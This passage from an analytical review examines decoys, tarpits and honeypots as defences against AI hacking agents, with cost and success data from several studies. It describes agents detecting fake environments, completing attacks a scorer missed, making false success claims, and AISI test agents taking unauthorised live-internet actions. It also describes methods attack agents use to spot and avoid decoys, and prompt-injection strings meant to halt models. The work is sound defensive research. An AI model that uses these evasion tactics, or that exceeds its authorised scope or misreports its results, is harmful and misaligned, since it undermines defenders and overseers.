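Several traps offer something valuable that takes a long time to get. Staged encryption presents encrypted material that the agent does real work to crack. A slow recovery service makes the agent wait and retry. Another decoy service returns endless pages. The name of lossy password recovery suggests that it gives the agent a password with parts missing. Request pacing limits how fast the agent can send requests. Needlestack apparently hides something of interest among a lot of similar material. There is also a trap called replication.

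Such traps could reinforce each other. In an invented example, a password is missing three characters, each a letter or digit, which leaves 62³, or 238,328, possibilities. A program testing guesses on the attacker's own machine may need only a moment to try them all. If the agent has to submit each guess to a service that accepts one per second, trying them all takes 66 hours, and two hours covers only 3% of them.

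The other two traps don't rely on giving the agent hard work. One is a fake penetration test report that lists resources that really are vulnerable and labels them as canaries. The other, called Grandstanding, is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

Tracebit tested each trap alone and all nine together, and compared the results with an account that had only ordinary canaries. Each of seven models faced these 11 conditions, with about ten runs per combination and 773 in total. Every agent had the same task, the same limited starting rights and two hours. Each could reach up to nine objectives, which covered accessing protected data, running code and gaining more rights. Tracebit excluded refusals, blocks by providers and technical failures, so the October results don't count a halted model as a success for the defence.

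In a November post on its methods, Tracebit reported that while it was building these tests, agents had recognised the simulated AWS as fake, found footholds left by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring program missed. Each run now starts in a fresh copy of the account. Without decoys, an agent needs 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise the most complex version, so two hours is a generous limit for an undefended account, though a real attacker might continue for longer.

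| Result, all seven models | Ordinary canaries | All nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Runs that reached an objective within two hours | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model spending per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

In *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, Townsend (2026) reported that the traps cut attack success by "up to 91%" and raised the cost of a success 23-fold. Despite the words "up to", 91% is the average drop in objectives achieved per run. The drop was 100% for four models and just over 50% for OpenAI's Astra. The share of runs with at least one success fell from 99% to 19%.

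### Where the 23-fold increase comes from

Spending per objective is total spending divided by the number of objectives reached. It rises if agents spend more, or if they spend the same and reach fewer objectives.

With all nine traps in place, the agents reached about 16 objectives in 70 runs. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which Tracebit left out of the cost figures because some of its records were incomplete, reached none of them. The other six models therefore spent about $498 over 60 runs (16 objectives at $31.10 each), or $8.30 per run. With ordinary canaries, a run cost about $3.30, assuming those six models reached objectives at roughly the average rate for all seven. Spending per run thus rose about 2.5 times, while objectives per run fell to about a ninth. The 23-fold increase in cost per objective came mostly from the higher failure rate, and much less from higher spending per run.

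Spending by individual models rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, and runtime by a factor of 2.8 to 8.9. Astra had the largest increase in both. Its average run lengthened from 9 minutes to 81 and its average spending rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while the average number of objectives it reached fell from 2.4 to 1.1. It still reached at least one objective in eight of ten runs, and the extra $16 or so per run would probably not deter many attackers.

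The traps cost the defender little during an attack because they follow fixed rules and call no model, whereas AgentSnare has to generate new parts of its fake server as the agent explores. The defender still has to pay to host the decoy services and keep them convincing, and the spending figures don't include this.

### Wasted effort and abandoned targets

The nine traps together produced the headline results, but the separate tests are more useful for finding out what protected the account.

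The fake report alone stopped GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek in nearly every run. These four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs with ordinary canaries, two of 40 with the report alone, and none of 40 with all nine traps. The other eight traps therefore prevented at most two more successes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The report protected the account by making agents give up on real targets. Some agents acted on its warnings and stopped early, without trying resources they could have exploited. Such a run may cost the attacker less than an ordinary one, so a study that measured only time and spending could rate one of the most effective traps as a failure. A bigger budget wouldn't help the attacker, because the agent wouldn't spend it on those targets.

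Staged encryption had the opposite effect on GLM 5.3. The average time to the first objective rose from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, but GLM reached an objective in all ten runs with the trap and all ten without it. The delay of about 27 minutes would be valuable to a security team that had received an alert and could cut off the agent's access in that time, but if nobody responded, the trap would not have protected anything.

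Useless work can also prevent an agent from succeeding within a fixed time. Cyber reached an objective within two hours in four of ten runs with a trap that Tracebit calls HTTP parser pressure, compared with at least nine of ten without it. The test doesn't show how many of the other six runs would have succeeded with more time.

In one run, GLM 5.3 received 825 pages from a decoy service, all built from the same six fragments. Tracebit reports that GLM identified the service as effectively endless but kept investigating it. In a test of the parser trap, GLM wrote that the "treadmill" had to end somewhere.

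GLM's run is better evidence than the 30-round tests of Mantis that a model may stay in a trap for a long time, even after working out what is happening. But it is only one run, and the number of pages may overstate the resources used, because an agent can write a short script to download hundreds of pages and then read only a summary.

### Two ways to misread the averages

An average time to the first objective leaves out every run that never reached one. Suppose that ten agents each succeed after five minutes when there is no trap. With a trap, four still succeed after five minutes and six never do. The average is still five minutes, although the trap stopped most of the attacks. If the agents' times varied and the trap mainly stopped the slower ones, the average would fall, and the trap would appear to have helped the attacker.

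Cyber's average with the parser trap has this problem, because it covers only the four successful runs. GLM's delay from staged encryption doesn't, since all of its runs succeeded in both conditions. Counting successes among all runs by a given time avoids the problem. By that measure, the nine traps together had a clear early effect. After five minutes, no agent had reached an objective, compared with 41 of 71 in the account with ordinary canaries. Tracebit treats the five-minute count as exploratory.

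The runtime and spending figures have a different flaw, because they include whatever the agent does after it succeeds. If an agent copies the protected data after 12 minutes and then spends 69 minutes in a decoy, its runtime is 81 minutes, but the attacker could have stopped it after 12 and avoided the remaining expense. Astra succeeded in most of its runs with all nine traps, so some of its 81 minutes and $21.77 may have been spent after it succeeded. Those figures are therefore upper limits on the time and money that the traps made Astra spend before its first success.

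### When the fake report helped the attacker

The fake report made Astra faster. More of Astra's runs reached an objective within five minutes with the report than without it. This comparison includes failed runs, so leaving them out can't explain the result.

The likely reason is that the report lists resources that are actually vulnerable. An agent that believes the labels avoids those resources, but one that doubts them can use the report as a list of targets. The report protected the account from four models but may have guided a fifth. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published research to end up in training data soon.

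### The same traps against a team of agents

In November, Tracebit tested the nine traps against ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had adopted over the summer. ARTEX gives a goal to a team of AI agents that work at the same time. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that agents running on a modified copy called AntiFox reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs in an account without traps and in 11 of 59 runs with them. All 59 runs with traps touched a canary. On five of the six models, half of the runs did so in under five minutes.

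The overall result resembles October's, but the results for individual models changed.

| Model | October study, all nine traps | ARTEX, all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Kimi | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

With about ten runs each, small differences mean little. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about a quarter. But Astra's fall from eight successes to none is too large to put down to chance, and it suggests that the harness can matter as much as the model. The fall may have happened because an agent in the team read the fake report and passed its warnings to the others.

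The ARTEX runs also suggest how much time a responder might have. GLM 5.3 first contacted a canary after a median of 2 minutes and 43 seconds, and the five runs that reached an objective took a median of 48 minutes to reach their first. With Cyber, the canary alert came after about a minute and a half, and the only successful run reached its objective after 12 minutes and 22 seconds.

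## Autumn 2026: agents that expect decoys

Most of the agents in these tests had no special knowledge of decoys. An attacker can supply that knowledge in advance, and *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured how much it helps.

### The same agent with and without knowledge of decoys

Rouxii is an attack framework in which a language model chooses among fixed probing programs, reads the results and judges whether each service is real, a honeypot or absent. Its two versions use the same models, probes and procedure, but the informed version's prompt also explains the known signs of honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues ran both versions on three open models against 11 arrangements of real and fake services, and repeated the whole experiment 12 times. The honeypots were Cowrie, an SSH decoy; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, which imitates fuel-tank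 gauges. For comparison, they ran PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT, which had no built-in knowledge of deception.

| Agent | Honeypots correctly identified | Real SSH servers mistaken for honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii, informed | 979 of 1,008 (97%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| Rouxii, uninformed | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 7 of 142 (4.9%) |
| PentestGPT | 106 of 1,008 (11%) | 19 of 101 (18.8%) |
| HackingBuddyGPT (SSH only) | 31 of 198 (16%) | 35 of 182 (19.2%) |

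The probes found telltale signs about equally often for both versions of Rouxii. Without the explanation, the models usually failed to recognise what the signs meant.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because 864 of the 1,008 honeypot instances were services run by Conpot or GasPot, and the test included no real industrial equipment. An agent could have scored perfectly on those 864 by calling every industrial service a honeypot. The prompt also described signs of the programs in the test. Like Degreaser, which looked for two known tarpits, Rouxii shows that an attacker can recognise widely used decoy software once somebody has published its signs. It provides little evidence about decoys the attacker has never seen.

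Cordeiro and colleagues didn't measure whether better judgement led to more break-ins on real systems. The closest they came was asking each model for its next step before and after telling it that some of the services were honeypots. The informed version switched from a planned attack to avoiding the target in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for the uninformed version. Some of those planned attacks were on real services, so the extra caution may have made the agent miss some real openings.

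Recognising a honeypot did not always save effort, either. Rouxii lets the model sabotage a honeypot it has identified, and the informed version chose to try in 655 of 663 cases.

PentestGPT wasted the most time. It failed to engage properly with 626 of the 1,008 honeypot instances, mostly because its general-purpose tools got no response from the industrial ones. Its runs with one model averaged 148 minutes. The uninformed version of Rouxii averaged about five minutes and reached a verdict on every honeypot, although most verdicts were wrong. Suitable tools therefore kept it from getting stuck, without it having to suspect a decoy.

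### AgentSnare against Rouxii

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4. The table compares the results with those of their earlier test, in which PentestGPT ran on the same model and had no warning.

| Result with AgentSnare in place | PentestGPT, unwarned | Rouxii, expecting decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all calls that went to the decoy | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Share of calls after first entry that went to the decoy | 45.0% | 50.2% |
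| Claims of success based on decoy evidence | 166 of 172 (96.5%) | 236 of 304 (77.6%) |
| Real applications exploited | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Rouxii spent at least as large a share of its effort on the decoy as PentestGPT did. It based a smaller share of its claims on evidence from the decoy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that checking for deception made it more cautious about what it submitted. However, Rouxii made 236 claims based on the decoy, compared with PentestGPT's 166. The share was smaller because Rouxii also made 68 claims based on other evidence, compared with PentestGPT's six, and none of those came from a verified break-in either. An operator would therefore have received more false successes from Rouxii than from PentestGPT.

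Doubt can change what an agent reports more easily than where it spends its effort. The agent can leave a doubtful password out of its report without making another call, but it can investigate a suspicious server only by sending more commands, each of which is another call to the decoy. AgentSnare keeps its replies consistent, so the extra commands expose few contradictions and the agent remains unsure. If it leaves, it has to go back to a website where it may have found nothing.

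This explanation fits the figures, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because Rouxii and PentestGPT also differ in their tools and prompts. The evidence that AgentSnare protects applications is also thin, because the attacker exploited only three of the 15 applications when they had no defence. If AgentSnare had no effect and the three successes fell at random among the 30 cases, all three would be in the undefended half about one time in nine.

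Other studies have also found that agents act on things they have flagged as suspicious. *Hacking the Hackers* (Horizon3.ai, 2026) summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who showed 21 models short pieces of reconnaissance data and asked what they would attack. The models still chose to attack 73% of the traps they identified in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 98% of all traps as suspicious and chose to attack 73% of all traps, while Llama 4 Maverick flagged only 10% and chose to attack 68%. But this was a questionnaire, and a model could choose a suspected trap without giving up other targets. As one would expect from that design, the traps had no significant effect on how often the models chose real weaknesses.

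Agents may also dismiss one item as a decoy but still trust others from the same source. In one run described in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX tried an administrator password from a planted file and called it a decoy when it didn't work. It then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine.

### Separating the decoy from the repair

Defenders often add a decoy alongside other changes to a system, so a test has to separate their effects. Ghifiardi did this in *Optional Traps* with a mock service whose debugging page leaked the key to its records. The decoy was a fake key with no hidden instructions, so it didn't depend on prompt injection. An agent running on a four-billion-parameter model attacked three versions of the service 20 times each. It could make eight requests per session, and its instructions specified where to look.

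| What the debugging page returned | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough to prevent every theft, and that the fake key added only detection. Without that row, the fake key would appear to have prevented the thefts. In the one session where the fake key didn't identify the attacker, the agent tried some other credential, failed and ran out of turns.

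No thefts remained once the leak was closed, so the test can't show that decoys never prevent theft. A better test would leave a second weakness in both repaired versions and give the agent enough requests to find it. Cutting off an agent that used the fake key might then stop it before it found that weakness. In a separate trial, an alert from a honeypot led the service to refuse the attacker's valid key within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

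Many earlier studies compared a system with decoys to one with no defence. Mantis and AgentSnare left the real flaw in place, so a repair can't explain why break-ins fell. But these comparisons can't show that a decoy is better than a repair, and an owner who knows about a flaw can fix it. Nobody compared the "Gingerbread House" with just blocking confirmed attackers, so detection may have provided most of its protection.

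Decoys are more useful when the owner doesn't know about the flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested RedHerring's source-code decoys in that situation. They left every real flaw in place, so the drop in discoveries must have come from the added code. They also tried harmless additions that didn't resemble a flaw. Agents used many tokens reading these, but their discoveries of real flaws fell much less than with the full decoys.

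### Does suspicion cost the attacker real targets?

An agent that expects decoys can waste less effort by rejecting anything doubtful, but it may then reject real openings too. The argument that a defender gains either way has four premises:

1. The agent's budget is too small to investigate everything.
2. At first sight, some real openings look as suspicious as some decoys.
3. Finding out which are real takes a lot of effort.
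4. The agent doesn't come back to what it has rejected.

If all four conditions hold, the agent can save effort on decoys only by missing some real openings. GPT-4o was an extreme case in CHeaT's tests. A warning in its standing instructions made it reject 94% of genuine items.

RedHerring's design nearly meets the first three premises. Its decoys look like the ordinary input-handling code around them and are very hard to rule out. An agent can keep investigating, skip all code of that kind, or report a flaw it hasn't proved. In one run, the model Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that it suspected a red herring, yet kept returning to the same code and submitted five failed attacks.

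When Zhang and colleagues warned this model about decoys, the decoys reduced its real discoveries by 37.2% instead of 60.4%, and the share of its output spent on decoys fell from about half to about 30%. But the warning also reduced the number of flaws the model found in code without decoys, so the 37.2% and 60.4% have different baselines, and comparing them exaggerates how much the warning helped.

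An attacker can get around the fourth premise more easily. Suppose a network has ten real openings that cost $1 each to exploit and ten decoys that cost $5 each to rule out. A trusting agent tries the twenty targets in random order. A suspicious agent rejects eight decoys and four real openings. A third agent suspects the same twelve targets but tries them last. The table shows roughly how many real openings each agent exploits.

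| Budget | Trusts everything | Rejects doubtful targets | Leaves doubtful targets until last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| $30 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| $60 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Suspicion helps the attacker when money is short. Permanently rejecting suspected decoys hurts only when the attacker could have afforded to try more targets, and postponing the suspected decoys instead avoids that loss. An operator who can restart an agent, or run several at once, can also make some runs trusting and others suspicious.

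Checks that take little effort undermine the second and third premises. The informed version of Rouxii recognised more honeypots than the uninformed one and mistook fewer real SSH servers for honeypots.

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such checks in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*. Their agent faced eight honeypots and 12 real, vulnerable machines. A check before entry rejected four of the honeypots and none of the real machines. The agent ranked the remaining machines, broke into the most promising and ran a second check once inside. This reduced the average cost of entering a honeypot from 50 cents to about four cents. With a budget of $5, the agent confirmed an average of 3.66 real machines, compared with 3.00 when it divided the budget equally and 2.33 when it chose at random. With $1, all three methods confirmed an average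 of a third of a machine, because the budget barely covered a single break-in.

These results come from three runs at each budget, using o3-mini, an older model that could break into only four of the real machines. The second check also had an easy task, because Xie and colleagues had configured the real machines and the honeypots to differ in a property that it measured. That difference may be less clear on real networks. Still, the test shows how the trade-off can fail when a check costs four cents and rarely rejects a real machine, because an agent can then afford to check every machine it finds.

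The trade-off also depends on the deception making something worthless look valuable. Tracebit's fake report did the opposite, so doubting it could lead an agent towards real openings.

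## Whether the added cost changes what attackers do

### When an attack stops paying

Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns the attacker V if it succeeds. The attacker expects to earn pV per attempt, so the attack stops paying when

pV < c, or V < c/p.

An attacker's average cost per success, including failed attempts, is c/p, where c is the cost of each attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. A trap can raise this cost by making attempts more expensive or successes rarer. A trap that multiplies it by m deters only attacks worth between c/p and m times c/p, because less valuable attacks were already unprofitable and more valuable ones remain profitable.

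Tracebit's nine traps together raised model spending per objective 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10. Suppose a criminal attacks thousands of small cloud accounts and earns $5 per objective, perhaps by reselling passwords. The traps turn a profit of $3.67 per objective into a loss of $26.10, so the criminal has to stop or look elsewhere. Now suppose that one company's records are worth $1 million to an intruder. The same traps reduce the profit by less than $30. Even if a success cost $1,400 without traps, a 23-fold rise would bring the cost to about $32,000, or 3% of what the records are worth.

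The traps may still protect the company, since they cut the share of runs that reached an objective from 99% to 19%. An intruder with only one attempt would expect to earn about $190,000 instead of $990,000, so the attack would still be worth trying. Tracebit concedes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel, but says the real value of deception is in stopping them from reaching their goal.

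Deterring the mass attacker takes many participants, much as stopping Code Red would have. In Tracebit's tests, a run cost about $3.30 and reached 2.48 objectives in an ordinary account, compared with $8.30 and 0.27 objectives in a trapped one. If a share s of all accounts has traps and the attacker can't tell which, the average cost per objective is

(3.30 + 5.00s) / (2.48 − 2.21s).

With traps in 10% of accounts, the cost is $1.68, so a criminal who earns $5 per objective carries on. The attack stops being profitable only when about 57% of accounts have traps. If the criminal ends every run once it has cost $3.30, that threshold rises to roughly 73%, even if no run in a trapped account succeeds.

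### What attacks cost in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the price of a run of that length at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. At November's list prices, the same number of tokens on Opus 5.5 would cost between $34 and $68, depending on how many came from the cache.

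Most runs don't take over the whole network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Pensar's *You Will Be Outspent on Tokens* (2026), a company's opinion piece, estimated that a takeover with Mythos Preview costs $12,000 to $17,000. That estimate charges full price for every input token, ignoring caching, and the same method gives at least $700 for an Opus 4.6 run that AISI priced at $85. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026) notes that Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a Mythos run probably cost about $425. A takeover would then cost about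 $1,400 if three runs in ten succeed, or $700 if six do. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack might cost more.

Smaller tasks cost much less. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave agents three attempts at each of 39 hacking challenges and capped most attempts at $2.10. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94% of attempts at a total cost of $42.47, or 39 cents per successful attempt. The paper's figure of $1.16 is higher because it divides the cost of all three attempts by the number of challenges solved.

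Xiao, Killian and colleagues also measured what attacks would earn, by testing agents on 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) on 3 October 2025. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476 in total. It found two it could rob, at a cost of $1,738 per contract found. Robbing them would have earned an average of $1,847 each. The average profit would have been $109, so a cost increase of just over 6% would have eliminated it.

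The table shows how a 23-fold rise in cost would affect each of these attacks, though nobody has tested Tracebit's traps on them. In each row, the rise would deter only attacks whose value to the attacker falls between the two amounts.

| Attack | Cost per success | 23 times that |
|---|---|---|
| One hacking challenge, GPT-5.5 | $0.39 | $9 |
| One hacking challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.06 | $24 |
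| Takeover of the simulated network, Mythos Preview | $700 to $1,400 | $16,000 to $33,000 |
| Theft from a smart contract, GPT-5 | $1,738 | $40,000 |

Smart contracts are harder to defend in this way than the small profit from attacking them suggests. The agent studied public code on its own copy of the blockchain, where it would not encounter a tarpit, so a defender would have to put the obstacles into the code, as RedHerring does. The value of a theft also varies enormously. In a separate test on contracts that thieves had already robbed, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million in simulated funds from a single flaw. One theft of that size in every 85 finds would pay for the search even at $40,000 per find.

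Attacks are also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the same computing budget bought 3.4 times as many successful exploits as six months earlier. If that rate continued, it would cancel a 23-fold cost increase in about 15 months.

These figures leave out the attacker's labour. When AISI tested its own research platform, a model found a multi-step attack for under £150 in tokens. In the same project, however, the most experienced engineers had to judge which reports were important. An attacker whose agents report false successes has a similar problem, and an hour of a skilled person's time can easily cost more than the run that produced the report.

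### How success grows with tokens

A trap that uses up tokens leaves fewer for the real attack. How much this matters depends on what those tokens would have achieved. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on the simulated network. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, a gain of just under two steps per doubling.

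On that curve, a trap that absorbs half of a 100-million-token budget reduces the agent's progress by about two of the 32 steps. The attacker can make up for this by doubling the budget, which costs another $85. Absorbing 90% of the tokens would reduce progress by about six steps. Wasting tokens is therefore an inefficient way to limit how far an agent gets, at least when the attacker can pay for more.

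A trap works better if the agent needs a minimum number of tokens to finish. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. As with caps on tool calls, a lower token cap helps the trap. To leave the agent with less than 30 million tokens, the trap has to absorb more than 70 million if the cap is 100 million, but only a little over 10 million if the cap is 40 million.

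Attackers have a reason to cap spending on each run even if they expect no traps. As the budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who finds the budget with the lowest cost per success can stop every run there. GPT-5.5 solved 92% of Kassianik and colleagues' challenges within 80 cents and 94% within the full $2.10, so a low cap would prevent few successes. It would prevent more with Opus 4.8, which went from 56% to 74% over the same range.

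### Stolen accounts and owned hardware

The deterrence condition assumes that the attacker pays c. Criminals can avoid paying by using stolen access to a model, which Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* calls "LLMjacking". They usually steal credentials for a cloud account, and its owner gets the bill. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a small startup whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. At $31.10 per objective, the cost with all nine of Tracebit's traps in place, $82,000 would pay for more than 2,600 objectives.

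Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe a November 2025 case in which an intruder took AWS keys from public storage and gained administrator rights eight minutes later. The intruder then checked that the victim's account wasn't logging its use of AI models, ran nine models at the victim's expense, and started a machine with eight graphics processors at $32.77 an hour. Several mistakes, including an attempt to download code from a repository that doesn't exist, suggest that the intruder was already using a language model. It is unclear whether the models run on the victim's account were used in the attack.

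When an agent runs on a stolen account, the cost of a tarpit falls on the victim of the theft, as with spammers' botnets. The thief still loses something, because the stolen access may not last and could have been used for other attacks or resold. It may also be hard to replace. Claude Fable 5 refused all of Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% of them before the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check and 87% afterwards, although other conditions may also have changed. A stolen account that has passed such a check could be worth more to an attacker than the tokens alone.

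An attacker can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained model, and run it on private hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. But it was well behind the newest closed models on the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

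On hardware the attacker owns, a trapped agent uses electricity and machine time. The lost machine time matters only if the attacker has more targets than the hardware can handle, because the trapped agent then delays an attack on somebody else. Rental prices roughly indicate the loss. If a machine at $32.77 an hour could run 30 agents at once, each agent would cost $1.09 an hour. Tracebit's traps lengthened Astra's average run by 72 minutes, and a delay of that length would cost $1.31 at this rate.

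### Delay as a race against the response

A trap that uses up too little of an attacker's resources to deter an attack may still give defenders time to stop it. Let a be the time between the first alert and serious harm without a trap, d the delay that the trap adds, and R the time defenders need to respond. The trap changes the outcome only if R is between a and a + d, because defenders who respond faster than that don't need the trap, and those who respond more slowly are too late even with it.

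In Tracebit's earlier tests, canaries gave defenders about eight minutes before an agent took a critical action. The staged-encryption trap later delayed GLM 5.3 by about 27 minutes. If a trap added the same delay after the alert, defenders would have about 35 minutes.

| Time needed to respond | No trap, 8 minutes available | With the trap, 35 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | In time | In time |
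| 20 minutes | Too late | In time |
| 60 minutes | Too late | Too late |

Published response times are scarce. During a 2026 evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, and it contained the incident within roughly an hour. These were AISI's own test agents, so a company facing an outside attacker might well need longer. A team that takes an hour would need a trap that adds at least 52 minutes. An hour would also have been too slow to stop the successful ARTEX runs in Tracebit's tests, which typically left defenders about 45 minutes with GLM and 11 with Cyber.

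Averages can also mislead a defender about the time available. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on realistic networks, found that the same system's results varied a lot from run to run. A team that can respond in 30 minutes may be able to stop an attack that takes the average time in the table, but not a faster one.

Defenders have more time to respond on larger networks. Bowley reports that the best Opus 4.6 run on AISI's simulated network took around ten hours to complete 22 of the 32 steps. If one of the early steps had set off an alert, defenders responding within an hour could have stopped the attack before it did most of its damage, even without a tarpit.

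### Blocking at the first alert

A defender who receives an alert can cut off the intruder's access immediately or let the trap run while investigating. Delay adds nothing if the block is automatic, like the one that took about 0.3 seconds in Ghifiardi's trial (first row of the table). Blocking also avoids the risk that the agent will leave the trap and return to the real target.

Current agents often leave signs that defenders can act on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* also found that agents set off warnings when defences were active. Newer models may be quieter, but a canary would still raise an alert if they triggered it.

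The intrusion that Brucato and Clark describe shows why blocking one identity may not be enough. The intruder used 19 identities (five user accounts and 14 sessions under borrowed roles) and changed internet address with every request. Blocking the identity that set off the first alert would have left up to 18 others, and the intruder needed only one to get back in. Blocking every suspicious account at once would have told the intruder that somebody was watching, and it could have interrupted the victim's own work, because four of the five user accounts had existed before the attack.

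A trap could keep an agent busy while defenders trace such identities. But it holds only the agent or session that enters it, and an attacker with administrator rights can copy data through another session in the meantime. The same intruder had prepared a backdoor that would give new credentials to anyone who visited a web address. The intruder's access was revoked before the backdoor was in place, and waiting longer might have allowed the intruder to finish it.

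At the first alert, defenders could automatically remove only the rights that allow the most lasting damage, such as creating keys and changing roles, and leave the decoys within reach. The intruder could then do less harm during the delay, and if any other identity touched a decoy, the defenders would know to revoke its access too.

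## What tarpits cost harmless agents and their users

Blocking a visitor or holding it in a trap makes sense only if the visitor is an intruder. Harmless programs also explore websites and company networks, often with the same models and tools as attackers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many harmless agents a working tarpit catches. The evidence consists of a few cases and some measurements of related problems, mainly blocking and false alarms.

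### Harmless visitors that can end up in a trap

An assistant such as ChatGPT may fetch a page because a user asked about it. It can enter a maze if the site mistakes it for a crawler, or if it follows a link hidden from people. Its provider or user then pays for the wasted tokens, and the user may get a wrong answer without knowing why.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited about 4,700 popular sites with a program that posed as the Chrome browser, then as various AI agents. When it posed as ChatGPT's page fetcher, it got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and a different page on 5%. A maze that replaced a site's ordinary pages would count as a different page. But the program also got different pages on 2.9% of sites when it used a made-up bot name, so fewer than 2% of sites seem to serve a different page because of ChatGPT's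 name. The program fetched at most three pages per site, so it would have missed most mazes behind hidden links.

Chen and colleagues also had six language models answer questions from both versions of a page. When the agent's version was a refusal, the share of answers that changed materially was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than between two ordinary visits. When the agent's version was a different text, the share was 31 to 60 points higher. Junk from a maze would probably mislead users similarly.

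Search and archive crawlers try to visit every page, so they can enter a maze through any link that the site's rules allow them to follow. Apple's and Google's crawlers, like those of AI companies, explored the endless website that Silvers built. SemrushBot, which collects data for search marketing, fetched robots.txt there more than a million times and still requested 45.7 million pages. Crawlers' owners pay for these downloads. Common Crawl also archived pages from mazes, so users of its archive get junk. A tarpit may also make its own site harder to find in search results. An article from United Nations University lists this among the criticisms of tarpits but doesn't measure it.

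LaBrea's fake machines distorted researchers' surveys of the internet, and website traps could do the same today. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), a study of how websites treat researchers' crawlers, surveyed 81 papers based on such crawls and found that 83% did not discuss whether sites had blocked the crawler. Researchers who overlook a refusal are even less likely to notice a convincing fake page, which can then mislead anyone who relies on their results.

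Authorised security testers run into traps because they do the same things as attackers, so WebMaze's tests also measure what a tester might lose. An owner who had hired a tester using the scanner AWE would have paid for a report that missed every known flaw on two of the three training sites. When Zeng and colleagues told the scanners about the decoys and instructed them to explore only genuine pages, decoys still made up 86% to 95% of the different pages they requested. A warning is therefore not enough, and the owner has to either give the tester a list of the decoys or switch them off.

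A company's own agents can fall into its traps too. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) describes a week of data from computers that the security company Sophos monitors. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules written to catch human intruders, for example by decrypting browser passwords or listing the credentials stored in Windows. These rules are alarms rather than tarpits, but an agent that lists every credential will also find the fake ones and may use them, as a legitimate agent did in Ghifiardi's trial.

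Tracebit's strings that make a model halt are a particular risk to harmless agents. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) expects more attackers to run local models without guardrails. At a company that uses commercial models, the strings could then stop its own agents more reliably than they stop intruders. Criminals have tried similar methods against defenders. Tracebit cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point about malware that contained a prompt injection for any AI tool inspecting it.

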